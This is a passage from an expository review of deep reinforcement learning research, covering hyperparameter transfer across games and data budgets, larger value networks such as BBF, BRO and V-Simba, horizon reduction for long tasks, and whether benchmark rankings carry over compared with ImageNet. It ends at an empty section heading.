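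Atari researchers often tune on a few games and then test on the rest, following an early suggestion to tune on five. This approach worked badly in simulations by Patterson and colleagues. When they tuned on two randomly chosen problems with three seeds, only about 40% of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms correctly across all six problems.

### Agents, data budgets and games

The history of DER suggests that the amount of training data can matter as much as the environment. In 2019 a new algorithm, SimPLe, beat Rainbow on Atari 100k. Other researchers then beat SimPLe with DER, which is the same algorithm as Rainbow with retuned hyperparameters. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) cite this history as motivation for a much larger test in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained DER and DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN,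 on 26 Atari games with many values of each hyperparameter. Each run lasted either 100,000 agent steps (400,000 frames) or 40 million frames, and there were about 108,000 runs in total.

Their measure shows whether the possible values of a hyperparameter keep the same ranking when something else changes. If three batch sizes rank first, second and third in one game and third, second and first in another, their ranks change by two, zero and two places. Dividing each change by two, the largest possible, and averaging the results gives a score of (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. A score of 0 means the order never changes.

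Settings mostly carried over between the two agents, with every score below 0.5. This is the least surprising result because both agents are forms of Q-learning.

Settings tuned for one data budget mostly didn't carry over to another. Adam's $\epsilon$ worked best below 0.00015 in the short runs and at 0.015 in the long ones. A network with convolutional layers a quarter of the usual width was the worst in short runs and the best in long ones.

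Settings carried over least between games. For DrQ(ε), a batch size of 4 was best in four games and worst in almost all the others. DER did best with a discount factor of 0.99 in 12 games, but in *Private Eye* that was the worst value tested.

The most dramatic case was *Gopher* in the long runs, where reducing DER's multi-step target from ten steps to one multiplied its score by about 28, and reducing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 multiplied it by 4.5. But DER's defaults were designed for a hundredth as much data, and it generally did better with shorter targets in long runs. The 28-fold gain therefore reflects both the game and the data budget.

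Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that no single group of settings will ever perform well in every environment. They tested two related agents on Atari, which isn't enough to prove such a broad claim. Their measure also tracks how the values of a setting rank, so it doesn't show how much score is lost by choosing the wrong one. DQN and Rainbow both play many Atari games well with one group of settings, even though other settings would do better in particular games.

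### Is supervised learning less sensitive?

None of these studies ran the same tests on image classifiers, so they don't show how much larger the problem is in RL. The evidence for image recognition is mostly of a different kind. For example, He and colleagues kept ResNet's starting learning rate when they moved to CIFAR-10, but they didn't show that it was the best rate for both datasets. A hyperparameter can carry over well enough to be useful and still fail the ranking test that Obando-Ceron and colleagues applied to Atari agents. A fair comparison would tune classifiers and RL agents equally thoroughly and report how much performance each loses, in its original units, when it has to use the same settings for every task.

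RL probably loses more. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suspect that the main cause is RL's changing data and targets, although they didn't test this explanation. RL's failures can also be severe. An enlarged network that scores 61 instead of 2,790, or a tuned setting that does worse than random play elsewhere, is a much bigger problem than a slightly less accurate classifier.

Choosing good settings is also easier in supervised learning, where practitioners can use cross-validation. They train on part of the labelled data, test on the rest, and repeat with different parts held back, judging every setting on the same examples. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that RL has no equally general method, and that it isn't obvious how to use cross-validation in RL.

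In a simulator, researchers can train with each setting and compare the scores. But every trial has to gather its own experience, so a physical robot would have to learn to walk again for each setting. *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization* (2021) notes that the cost and risk of collecting data make exhaustive searches very expensive.

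### Automatic tuning and its cost

Software can search for good settings. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. Evolutionary methods train a population of agents, keep the better ones and alter their settings. *Towards Automatic Actor-Critic Solutions to Continuous Control* describes an evolutionary method that removes the need to choose SAC's RL-specific hyperparameters by hand. It beat well-tuned versions of SAC on popular tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and found good policies for less common control tasks outside simulated robotics. This is encouraging for newcomers, because usually nobody has published good settings for their problem.

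Deep RL algorithms have too many possible settings to test them all. Adkins and colleagues count 16 hyperparameters in DQN, 25 in Rainbow and 24 in PPO, not counting the design of the network. Their own study varied only four and still took about 4.5 years of GPU time. Trying five values for each of PPO's 24 hyperparameters would mean testing about $6 \times 10^{16}$ combinations.

Even a small search can take a lot of computing time. In the experiments by Obando-Ceron and colleagues, one run of 40 million frames took one to two days on a GPU, so trying 20 settings with five seeds each on a single game would take 100 to 200 GPU-days. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs per game on the full Atari benchmark take more than 1,000 GPU-days. Testing 20 settings that way would take more than 20,000 GPU-days, or about 55 years on one GPU.

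The obvious ways to save money on tuning all have problems. Shorter runs may make the wrong settings look best, as they did for Adam's $\epsilon$. Using fewer seeds makes it more likely that a setting will score best by luck, and tuning on a few environments gave unreliable rankings even on small problems.

An alternative is to adjust settings while the agent learns, as SAC does with the weight on its entropy bonus. Obando-Ceron and colleagues favour this approach, but say that doing it properly would require better ways to measure how environments differ. Automatic tuners also have their own settings, which Adkins and colleagues call "hyper-hyperparameters". They suggest applying their sensitivity measure to the tuners to find out whether the tuners are less sensitive than the algorithms they tune.

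## Have better neural-network architectures reduced the need for different algorithms?

DQN already used a convolutional network, so RL's difficulties don't come from ignoring vision research. But for years, enlarging networks helped RL much less than it helped vision. ResNet became more accurate as it grew from 18 layers to 152, while most successors to DQN kept its three convolutional and two fully connected layers for about a decade. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) found that simply enlarging an agent's network usually lowered its performance on the Atari 100k benchmark. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks for simulated robots stayed small too, partly because larger ones often diverged.

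Larger networks now help RL agents, as long as other parts of the training keep the networks stable. In some robot tasks, they have made special RL techniques unnecessary. They have helped much less with long tasks, where the choice of algorithm still matters a great deal.

### Networks that stop learning

Loss of plasticity is one proposed reason why larger networks failed. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly as a value network's inability to fit targets that appear later in training. Earlier researchers had linked the problem to large weights and the number of updates. Rybkin and colleagues found that high learning rates made the weights grow, and that agents making more updates per step needed lower learning rates.

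Normalization layers keep the signals inside a network at a standard size, but they can also slow learning. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *V-Simba*, explain that multiplying a layer's weights $W$ by $c$ leaves its normalized output unchanged, while the gradient shrinks:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{Norm}\big|_{cW} = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{Norm}\big|_{W}$$

If the weights double, the gradient halves. A plain gradient step then changes the layer a quarter as much relative to its weights, so a network with growing weights learns more and more slowly. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking every weight a little at each update.

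Another symptom is dormant units, which hardly respond to any input. Kim and colleagues count a unit as dormant if its average absolute output is at most a tenth of its layer's average. They compared four networks on Dog Stand, in which a simulated dog learns to stand up using only camera images. Two older designs had many dormant units and exploding weights and gradients, and they learned poorly. But the network with the fewest dormant units, taken from the MR.Q algorithm, scored lower than Kim and colleagues' own. Dormant units can be a warning sign, but removing them isn't enough to make an agent learn well.

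### Overfitting to early data and to bad targets

An agent collects its first experiences when it has learned almost nothing. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues showed that RL networks tend to overfit to this early data. They periodically reset the last layers to random weights but kept the agent's replay memory, so the new layers could learn from everything it had collected. D'Oro and colleagues later moved the convolutional layers part of the way back to random weights as well. Their agent could then make 16 updates per step without getting worse, whereas DQN makes one update every four steps.

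Fu and colleagues found a different kind of overfitting, which affects small networks more than large ones. They trained critics with layers between 256 and 4,096 units wide and tested them on experiences held back from training. In the small networks, larger batches reduced the error on the training data but could increase it on the held-back data. The large networks could use much larger batches before their error on the held-back data rose.

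Their explanation is that a small network can't correct one value without disturbing others, so a precise update towards its current targets may spoil the targets it computes later. To test this, they trained a second critic to match the first one's targets without influencing them. Even a large second critic did badly on held-out data when the targets came from a small network, but small ones could often match a large network's targets well. Large networks therefore have an advantage specific to RL, which is that they produce better training targets.

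### Turning values into categories

A value network usually learns by regression, reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the target. The gradient grows with that difference, so if the values become 100 times as large, the updates can too. This is awkward in RL, where the rewards and the agent's estimates can change scale during training.

Researchers can turn the problem into classification instead. V-Simba's critic predicts a probability for each of 101 possible values from −5 to 5, spaced 0.1 apart. A target of 2.34, for example, becomes a 60% probability of 2.3 and a 40% probability of 2.4. With the usual classification loss, the gradient on each of the network's output scores can't exceed 1, however wrong the prediction is. V-Simba also divides rewards by the typical variation in recent returns, which helps keep the values within the range. Rainbow used the same idea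 earlier, with 51 possible returns.

### Larger networks on Atari

Schwarzer and colleagues' BBF algorithm combines several of these remedies. It replaces DQN's network with a 15-layer residual network and makes each layer four times as wide. Its interquartile mean score on Atari 100k was above human level and about twice that of its predecessor, SR-SPR, with nearly the same amount of computation. Training took about six hours on one GPU.

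Performance depended on both the network and the training procedure. BBF kept improving as its network grew to about four times the standard width, while SR-SPR stopped improving at one or two times that width. For both algorithms, the residual network scored higher than DQN's older design at every width, even though the older design had about 50% more weights.

BBF makes eight updates per agent step, uses weight decay, and resets its network more strongly than SR-SPR does. After each reset, its multi-step targets shrink from ten steps to three and its discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997. Murphy ranks the larger network as BBF's most important component, ahead of the extra updates and the resets. Even so, Schwarzer and colleagues call a one-size-fits-all solution "unrealistic" because RL problems vary so much.

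### Larger critics for robots

Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) did something similar for continuous actions in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*. Their algorithm, BRO, is a version of SAC with a critic of about 5 million weights, roughly seven times the usual size. The critic's network, BroNet, has residual blocks with a normalization layer after every fully connected layer.

One experiment compared BroNet with a plain network and with an earlier residual design that uses spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input. All three ran inside BRO on simulated-dog tasks, which are notoriously hard. The table shows final scores, with the other measures averaged over training.

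| | BroNet | Spectral normalization | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 763.5 | 73.5 | 167 |
| Value estimate | 58 | 154 | 120,000 |
| Error against the training target | 0.38 | 43,100 | 60,300,000 |
| Gradient size | 35.5 | 88 | 96,100 |

The plain network's value estimates exploded. Spectral normalization kept the estimates and gradients moderate, but the network still couldn't fit its targets.

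Across 40 robot tasks from three benchmarks, BRO beat the leading algorithms after a million steps. On seven of the hardest tasks, TD-MPC2, a strong model-based algorithm, needed about 2.5 times as many steps to match BRO. Performance improved with the critic's size up to about 5 million weights, then levelled off. Enlarging the actor didn't help and sometimes reduced performance.

BRO also provides the best evidence that a network can replace parts of an algorithm. Nauman and colleagues used the average of two critics' estimates, whereas TD3 takes the lower one. This improved results without causing overestimation, because the regularized network already kept the value estimates from growing too large. Smaller batches, optimistic exploration and predicting a distribution of returns all helped critics with 1 or 5 million weights, but not one with 26 million. The largest critic also did almost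 as well without resets.

BroNet alone didn't replace BRO. When Nauman and colleagues put BroNet into standard SAC, the results were weak, and they still needed weight decay, resets and better exploration to benefit from a larger critic.

### From SimBa to V-Simba

SimBa (2024) and SimbaV2 (2025) are further residual designs for robot tasks with numerical inputs. They limit the growth of a network's signals, weights and gradients. Kim and colleagues adapted them to camera images in V-Simba, published in August 2026. Normalizing large images takes a lot of computation, so V-Simba first shrinks an 84×84 image to 21×21. It has 5.0 million weights and trains slightly faster than DrQ-v2, a widely used version of DDPG for images that has 7.2 million.

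Kim and colleagues tested V-Simba with SAC on 29 tasks from three benchmarks, with the same settings for every task and a fixed rule for choosing the discount factor. The combination matched or beat the leading methods overall. In a million frames, it solved or nearly solved three simulated-hand tasks with rare rewards, while the previous best method, DrM, learned nothing useful. It was competitive with MR.Q on the hardest walking and balancing tasks, but neither method fully solved them.

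They then removed one part at a time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full version averaged 0.549 across the 29 tasks. The average fell to 0.492 without normalization layers or without weight decay, to 0.504 with ordinary regression, and to 0.526 without residual connections. Each version used only three random seeds, and every drop was smaller than the reported uncertainty, so these figures don't show which part matters most.

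### Does more computation reliably help?

RL researchers often describe value learning as too erratic to scale in a planned way. Rybkin and colleagues tested this with SAC, BRO and a third algorithm, PQL, on 12 robot tasks. They varied $\sigma$, the number of updates per agent step, and found that the amount of experience needed to reach a given score follows a simple curve:

$$D(\sigma) \approx D_{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

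More updates reduce the experience an agent needs, but only down to a minimum, $D_{\min}$. Curves fitted to small runs predicted the results of larger ones well. The best batch size and learning rate both fell predictably as the number of updates rose.

Rybkin and colleagues kept the network's size fixed. Fu and colleagues varied it, using BRO and SimbaV2, and found that larger networks also predictably reduced the experience needed. Their formula was off by about 18% on average when they applied it to larger networks and more updates than they had used to fit it.

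These results are encouraging, but they don't give a newcomer settings that work for every task. Rybkin and colleagues fitted a separate constant for each task when predicting batch sizes and learning rates. Fu and colleagues found that some tasks benefited more from a larger network and others from more updates. The best batch size could differ by a factor of 40 between small and large networks, although moderate errors in choosing it did little harm. Training with a batch between a quarter and half of the best size took about 26% more experience.

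### Park's objection

Seohong Park, an RL researcher at Berkeley, doubts that more computation is enough for harder problems. In *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (Park, 2025), he distinguishes learning more tasks from learning tasks that need longer chains of decisions. He thinks current Q-learning doesn't scale to problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions. He points out that AlphaZero, the Dota 2 program OpenAI Five and RL on language models didn't rely on one-step Q-learning.

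He argues that bootstrapping errors add up over a long task. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) show that for a fixed policy in a deterministic task without discounting, the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the mismatches between each estimate and its target from that state onwards. A network can therefore fit its targets closely and still badly misestimate the value of the starting state in a task with thousands of steps.

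Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with offline RL on four very long simulated tasks: moving eight cubes with a robot arm, two button puzzles and a giant maze for a humanoid robot. They collected up to a billion transitions for each task, about 1,000 times the usual amount, and gave the agents exact states instead of images. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the cubes.

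They then trained a larger network, with 591 million weights, for eight days using one of the methods, a version of SAC that stays close to the recorded actions. The larger network did better on some tasks but still didn't master them. Residual networks and transformers gave similar results.

A version of the combination lock helped isolate the cause. A wrong choice sends the agent back to the start, but the dataset covers every choice, so the agent doesn't need to explore. DQN with one-step targets got much worse as the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 steps. DQN with 64-step targets did much better, since it has to pass values back through only 64 estimates instead of 4,096. Both fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much less accurate, and a larger network helped it little or not at all.

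Park and colleagues call the remedy horizon reduction. Multi-step targets often improved results on the robot tasks without changing the network's size. Their own method, SHARSA, also divides decision-making between two policies. One proposes several subgoals, a value function picks the best, and the other chooses the actions to reach it. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered them.

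This doesn't contradict the predictable curves, because Rybkin and colleagues measured how quickly agents reach attainable scores, while Park and colleagues looked for tasks where standard methods stop improving. The robot experiments were entirely offline, so they don't prove that an agent collecting its own data would hit the same limit.

Some of the alternatives avoid bootstrapping. Contrastive RL, which learns to recognize which later states follow from an action, did much better than the other standard methods in the giant maze. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang et al., 2025) used this approach and found that making networks extremely deep can give them new goal-reaching abilities. *RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025) proposes a different algorithm, which divides a long problem into smaller ones.

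### The same network with different algorithms

Kim and colleagues' test on Dog Stand is the most direct check of whether one network can help several algorithms. They ran all four networks with both DDPG and SAC, and V-Simba's network did best with each. However, they used only one task, and the two algorithms are similar in that both learn action values from stored experience. One of the networks that did badly used residual blocks from IMPALA, the design BBF had successfully enlarged for Atari. A network that works well with one algorithm and benchmark may therefore need changes for another.

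Xu and colleagues instead kept the network the same and changed the targets. Multi-step targets follow the recorded actions, so they can undervalue a state if some of those actions were poor. Xu and colleagues' method, HQL, extends a target through a recorded action only if the critic gives that action at least as high a value as the best of several alternatives. On eight robot tasks lasting 1,000 to 5,000 steps, every method used the same large residual network and a classification loss. A version of HQL succeeded 82% of the time, against 53% for fixed 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets. These results come from one seed, but HQL also did better than fixed targets across five seeds on a different group of tasks.

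In that second group, Q-chunking, a method that chooses eight actions at a time, succeeded every time on a task with two cubes but never in two humanoid mazes. Xu and colleagues suggest that it struggles because there are too many possible sequences of eight humanoid actions to search, and the robot can't correct itself until all eight are finished.

A better architecture can remove much of the instability in value learning, along with the need for some of the techniques used to control it. It also makes a given algorithm work on more tasks with the same settings, as V-Simba shows. But researchers must still choose how far into the future a target should extend and how many actions the agent should choose at once, and on long tasks those choices can determine whether the agent learns at all.

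## Does success on one benchmark predict success on another?

Success on one benchmark often doesn't predict success on another, even when the two look nearly identical. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares two common versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. One version comes from OpenAI Gym and the other from the DeepMind Control Suite, and both run in the MuJoCo simulator. With 30 seeds per algorithm, SAC learned to hop in the Gym version but did poorly in the DeepMind version. Two model-based algorithms, MBPO and ALM, did at least as well as SAC in the Gym version but earned no reward in the DeepMind version.

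The DeepMind robot has one more joint, and its reward always lies between 0 and 1. Gym also ends the episode when the robot falls, whereas the DeepMind version continues without reward until step 1,000. To see whether this explained the results, Voelcker and colleagues removed the early ending from the Gym version. MBPO then did poorly, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, so the ending can't be the whole explanation. Model-based learning doesn't explain the results either, since TD-MPC2, which is also model-based, does well on the DeepMind Hopper. SAC, MBPO and ALM were all first tested on the Gym version, and their designs may suit it in ways that nobody has identified.

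A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, gets no reward and is meant to learn a set of clearly different skills. In its original Gym tests, the robot learned various ways of moving. In the DeepMind version, it went straight into a pose and held it, with a different pose for each skill. Poses are easy to tell apart, and without episodes ending early, nothing made the robot keep moving.

### What counts as "Atari"?

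In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) argues that two researchers who both say they tested an algorithm on Atari may have tested it on different problems. The games themselves haven't changed since the 1980s, but agents play them through the Arcade Learning Environment, which controls an emulator of the console. Most researchers add another software library on top, and both have options that change what the agent sees and does.

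*Frame skipping* repeats each chosen action for several frames, now usually four, though the first Atari experiments used five. The software then combines the last two frames into one image by keeping the larger value of each pixel. *Frame stacking* gives the network several of these images at once, usually four. With both defaults, the network's input draws on eight of the last 16 frames, which span about a quarter of a second of play. The skip affects how quickly the agent reacts, and the stack affects how long its memory is. Castro trained DQN on five games with five seeds, using several values for each setting, and both settings had a large effect on its scores. If one screen image were the full state, the size of the stack shouldn't matter so much. He concludes that researchers should treat Atari as a partially observable problem.

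The joystick and button allow 18 actions, but some have no separate effect in some games. By default, most libraries offer only a *reduced action set*, which has eight actions in *Phoenix*. Reducing the action set changed DQN's results considerably. *Pong* and *Breakout* originally used a paddle controller that turned smoothly, which the standard software replaces with a few discrete movements.

The popular libraries all clip rewards by default, as the original DQN did, which hides the size of rewards from the agent. But losing a life ends the episode by default in Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, and not in Dopamine or Gymnasium. This affects what the agent learns because DQN adds the estimated value of the next state to its target only if the episode continues. Suppose the agent makes a move that loses a life, and it can expect a discounted reward of 50 from its remaining lives. With a discount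 factor of 0.99, the target for that move is 49.5 if play continues and 0 if the episode ends. If a safe move is worth 60, the first agent learns that losing the life is 10.5 worse than the safe move, and the second learns that it is 60 worse. Castro found that this setting can also have a large effect on DQN's performance.

Other options add randomness. The original console was deterministic, so an agent could in principle do well by memorizing a sequence of button presses. To prevent this, most software starts each episode with up to 30 steps of doing nothing. The Arcade Learning Environment can also make actions "stick" by repeating the previous action, which it does a quarter of the time by default.

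Researchers who use identical software may still test on different games, because running all of the roughly 60 games takes a lot of computation and many papers report only a subset. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on several subsets, with five seeds per game. The ranking of the two could change dramatically with the games chosen, even though Rainbow is DQN with six improvements. Other researchers have proposed standard sets of five and ten games, chosen statistically to keep algorithms in roughly the same order as the full collection. These would make papers easier to compare, but an average over ten games still doesn't show which games an algorithm is good at.

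### Ten algorithms on 114 datasets

The largest test of whether algorithm rankings carry over from one benchmark to another comes from offline learning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 162,864 policies, trained with ten algorithms on 114 datasets using nearly a million GPU-hours. Half the datasets involve continuous actions, mostly for simulated robots, and the other half come from Atari games. The study ran all ten algorithms on the continuous tasks and five of them on Atari, typically with 200 settings for each algorithm and dataset.

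Six of the algorithms imitate the behaviour recorded in the log. The simplest is behaviour cloning (BC), which learns to predict the recorded action in each state. BCP does the same but can leave out the less successful episodes. ACT predicts a short sequence of actions at a time, and Decision Transformer (DT) predicts actions that fit a requested total reward. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy are more elaborate forms of imitation. The other four algorithms, BCQ, CQL, IQL and ReBRAC, learn action values, with safeguards against overrating actions that the log rarely contains.

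In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the average score in the recorded data. Each figure is the interquartile mean score over a group of datasets, after tuning. The analysis leaves out five Atari datasets with almost no reward.

| Task group | Datasets | Best algorithm | ACT | BCQ | BCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | ACT | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
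| Adroit (robot hand) | 12 | DT | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Kitchen (robot arm) | 3 | ACT | 2.13 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| PointMaze (moving point in a maze) | 8 | BCQ | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| MuJoCo (mostly walking robots) | 28 | IQL | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Atari | 52 | BCP | not tested | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Some of these wins are weak evidence. DT scored 0.75 on the robot-hand tasks, but with an uncertainty of about 0.5 either way, so BCP at 0.69 may be just as good. The failures are more informative. BCQ led on PointMaze, but its version for discrete actions barely beat a random policy on Atari. CQL finished last on the continuous tasks but third on Atari, with 0.91. To check CQL's last-place result, Omi and colleagues ran its inventors' own code on many of the same tasks, and it did no better.

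ACT had the best overall score on the 57 continuous datasets. To find out how often a smaller benchmark would have produced a different winner, Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes. An algorithm other than ACT came first, on two different summary scores, in 24.7% of the subsets with ten datasets, 20.8% with 15, 15.45% with 20 and about 10% with 25. Ten is a realistic size, since the original tests of DT on continuous tasks used 12. The researchers also searched their random subsets and found ones with 10 to 12 datasets that made ACT, DT or BCQ the clear winner. Someone who wanted to promote any of the three could have built a respectable-looking benchmark for it. The leading algorithms often had similar scores, though, so in many subsets the change of winner probably made little practical difference.

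### Settings, seeds and sources of data

For 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds. Excluding outlying settings reduced this to 83%. The search ranges were wide, with most learning rates running from 0.00001 to 0.01, so they were bound to include some very bad settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the choice of setting affected scores only about as much as the seed did. Running more seeds therefore can't correct a comparison in which one algorithm has poor settings. When Omi and colleagues replaced published settings with tuned ones on 49 datasets, IQL overtook BCQ.

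They also compared whole rankings, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items, and ignores how far apart their scores are. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of algorithms. If $C$ pairs are in the same order on both lists and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then for $n$ algorithms

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Four algorithms form six pairs, so if two rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbours, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

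Omi and colleagues sorted the continuous datasets into five groups by the source of the recorded behaviour: people, RL agents, scripted controllers, cloned policies, or RL agents working with a planner. On average, the rankings from two groups had a tau of only about 0.17, which means that about 26 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten algorithms were in the same order in both rankings and 19 were not. For random groups of the same sizes, tau was still only 0.26, or about 28 pairs in the same order. Most of the disagreement would therefore have appeared however the researchers had divided the datasets, because four of the five groups contain only four to eight datasets.

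The source of the data is also hard to separate from the task. Judging by the dataset descriptions, the scripted group is the eight PointMaze datasets and the group with planners is the six AntMaze ones. A low tau between those groups may therefore reflect the difference in robots rather than in data sources. The robot-hand tasks allow a cleaner comparison because each has data from several sources. On the door-opening task, DT scored 1.23 and ACT 0.06 with data from a cloned policy mixed with the demonstrations it had learned from. With 25 human demonstrations, DT scored 0.04 and ACT 0.52. So the ranking of two algorithms can reverse even when the robot and the goal stay the same, although the human dataset's small size may be part of the reason.

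### Defaults that did carry over

Good hyperparameter settings transferred better than rankings did. For each of six algorithms, Omi and colleagues pooled the best tenth of the settings from each training environment and used the median value of each hyperparameter as the new default. They then tested these defaults on 25 held-out environments. The interquartile mean rose from 0.47 with a popular library's defaults to 0.70, while full tuning on each dataset reached 0.93. The new defaults could thus provide half the benefit of full tuning without any further trials.

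The method works because each hyperparameter tends to have a broad range of values that perform well across different tasks. It misses the other half of the benefit partly because tasks differ in which hyperparameters matter most. ACT's performance, for example, usually depends most on its learning rate, but in some tasks it depends more on how many actions ACT carries out before predicting again.

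The best algorithm was partly predictable too. Omi and colleagues trained a statistical model to recommend three algorithms based on a description of the dataset, including its source and the length of its episodes. For kinds of environment that the model hadn't seen, its three suggestions included the best algorithm 63% of the time, compared with 47% for always suggesting the three algorithms with the best average performance.

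These findings concern offline learning and may not hold for online RL. An online agent has to explore, so poor settings can harm both the data it collects and what it learns from that data. Several of the ten algorithms also only imitate the data they are given, and have no counterpart among agents that learn by trial and error. There is less online evidence, but it agrees with the offline findings. Besides the example of the two Hoppers, Fujimoto and colleagues found little transfer between benchmarks when they tested their general-purpose algorithm, MR.Q.

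### Why researchers design for the benchmark

Researchers usually justify a new RL algorithm by showing that it beats earlier ones on standard environments. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) surveyed RL papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Among those with experiments, 91% measured performance this way. Only about 35% of papers included controlled experiments to find out how an algorithm works.

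This gives researchers a reason to fit algorithms to benchmarks. They try out ideas and choose settings on the environments that reviewers will expect to see, and they keep the ideas that raise the score. Testing on an unfamiliar benchmark takes extra work and might make the algorithm look worse. Even without bad faith, over the years this produces algorithms specialized for Atari or MuJoCo. Castro adds that once scores on a benchmark are hard to improve, researchers have an incentive to move to another where gains come more easily, even if nobody yet understands why the older methods worked.

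More rigorous comparisons of algorithms would help, but Jordan and colleagues doubt that most researchers have the computing resources for them. In their tests with eight algorithms and 14 simple environments, reliable comparisons needed so many runs that typical studies would have to use at least 20 to 50 times as much computing. Even then, a benchmark would show only that an algorithm did well, not why. They recommend supplementing benchmarks with small, carefully controlled experiments, which can answer useful questions on almost any budget.

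Castro builds on this proposal. He wants researchers to spell out how their software turns a game into a mathematical problem, including the options for frames, actions and lives. He thinks they should tune on one set of games and compare algorithms on another, as early Atari researchers did. He also wants them to report each game separately and look for patterns in where a method helps, instead of relying on one average. He would keep Atari for this work, since researchers know it well and professional designers made the games for people to enjoy. Such games are less likely to favour an RL researcher's ideas than environments built to show off a new method.

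His advice would make it easier to see why an algorithm that succeeds on one benchmark fails on another, which would help someone choose an algorithm for a new problem. It wouldn't by itself make any algorithm more general. Voelcker and colleagues go further and ask for measurable properties, such as the effective horizon, that would show which benchmarks resemble each other. Labels such as "legged robot" aren't enough, given what happened with Hopper.

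### Didn't vision researchers chase a benchmark too?

Image-recognition researchers spent most of the 2010s competing for higher scores on ImageNet, under much the same incentives, and the field advanced quickly, as Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He also accepts most criticisms of benchmarks, but thinks they worked in vision because networks kept their ImageNet ranking on other datasets, even though their exact accuracy changed.

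There is good evidence that success on one benchmark predicts success on another, at least when both use similar photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested networks on new pictures from the same categories. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the ranking barely changed. On one version of the new test, none of the 13 best networks moved by more than one place. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes much lower scores but stable rankings on LAIONet, another alternative to ImageNet.

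Those tests reused networks that had already learned from ImageNet. The fairer comparison with RL is algorithm transfer, in which each network trains from scratch on the new data. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) did this in *ImageNot*, with a dataset they made as different from ImageNet as they could. It has the same number of categories as ImageNet but none in common, and software chose and labelled the pictures from the web without human checks. Nine networks, from 2012's AlexNet to a vision transformer, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy relative to AlexNet was also nearly the same on both datasets, with a correlation of 0.99. The networks needed some tuning to train well on the new pictures, and each got the same tuning budget.

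When networks are trained from scratch, ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy less reliably on smaller datasets. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks on 12 datasets. When the networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new datasets was 0.96. When they started from random weights, the correlation was only 0.55 overall, with 0.86 on the five larger datasets and 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images, which is too low to rule out chance. Pretraining is therefore part of the reason ImageNet accuracy reliably predicts accuracy on other image datasets.

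Progress on ImageNet did not always help with practical problems either. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tuned 19 pretrained networks on six datasets that experts had collected for tasks such as finding eye disease or identifying animals in camera-trap photos. Among networks with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy added 0.05 points or less on four of the six datasets, so going from 70% to 83% would add less than a point. The gains were larger for camera traps, at 0.11 points, and for images of proteins in cells, at 0.29. More varied training images still improved the eye-disease scores when newer networks did not, so those scores had not reached a ceiling.

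ImageNet rankings don't always carry over, and the contrast with RL arises partly because the vision studies compared networks while the RL studies compared training procedures. A new image dataset also keeps the same form of problem, with a picture as input and a category as output, whereas the two Hopper environments differ in their joints, their rewards and what happens after a fall.

RL benchmarks are also usually collections of separate tasks. An Atari score averages dozens of games, so it depends on which games it includes and how much each counts. Hardt sees the same weakness in the multi-task benchmarks that researchers now use for language models, where adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models. He says the stable rankings of the ImageNet years don't extend to these benchmarks.

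The consequences of a wrong choice differ even more between image classification and reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues found that a better ImageNet score made no measurable difference on satellite photographs, so someone who picks an older network for that job loses almost nothing. But if someone picks MBPO because it did well on Gym's Hopper, the simulated robot won't learn to hop when they train it on DeepMind's version of the task.

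## How far have the methods reached beyond simulated games?

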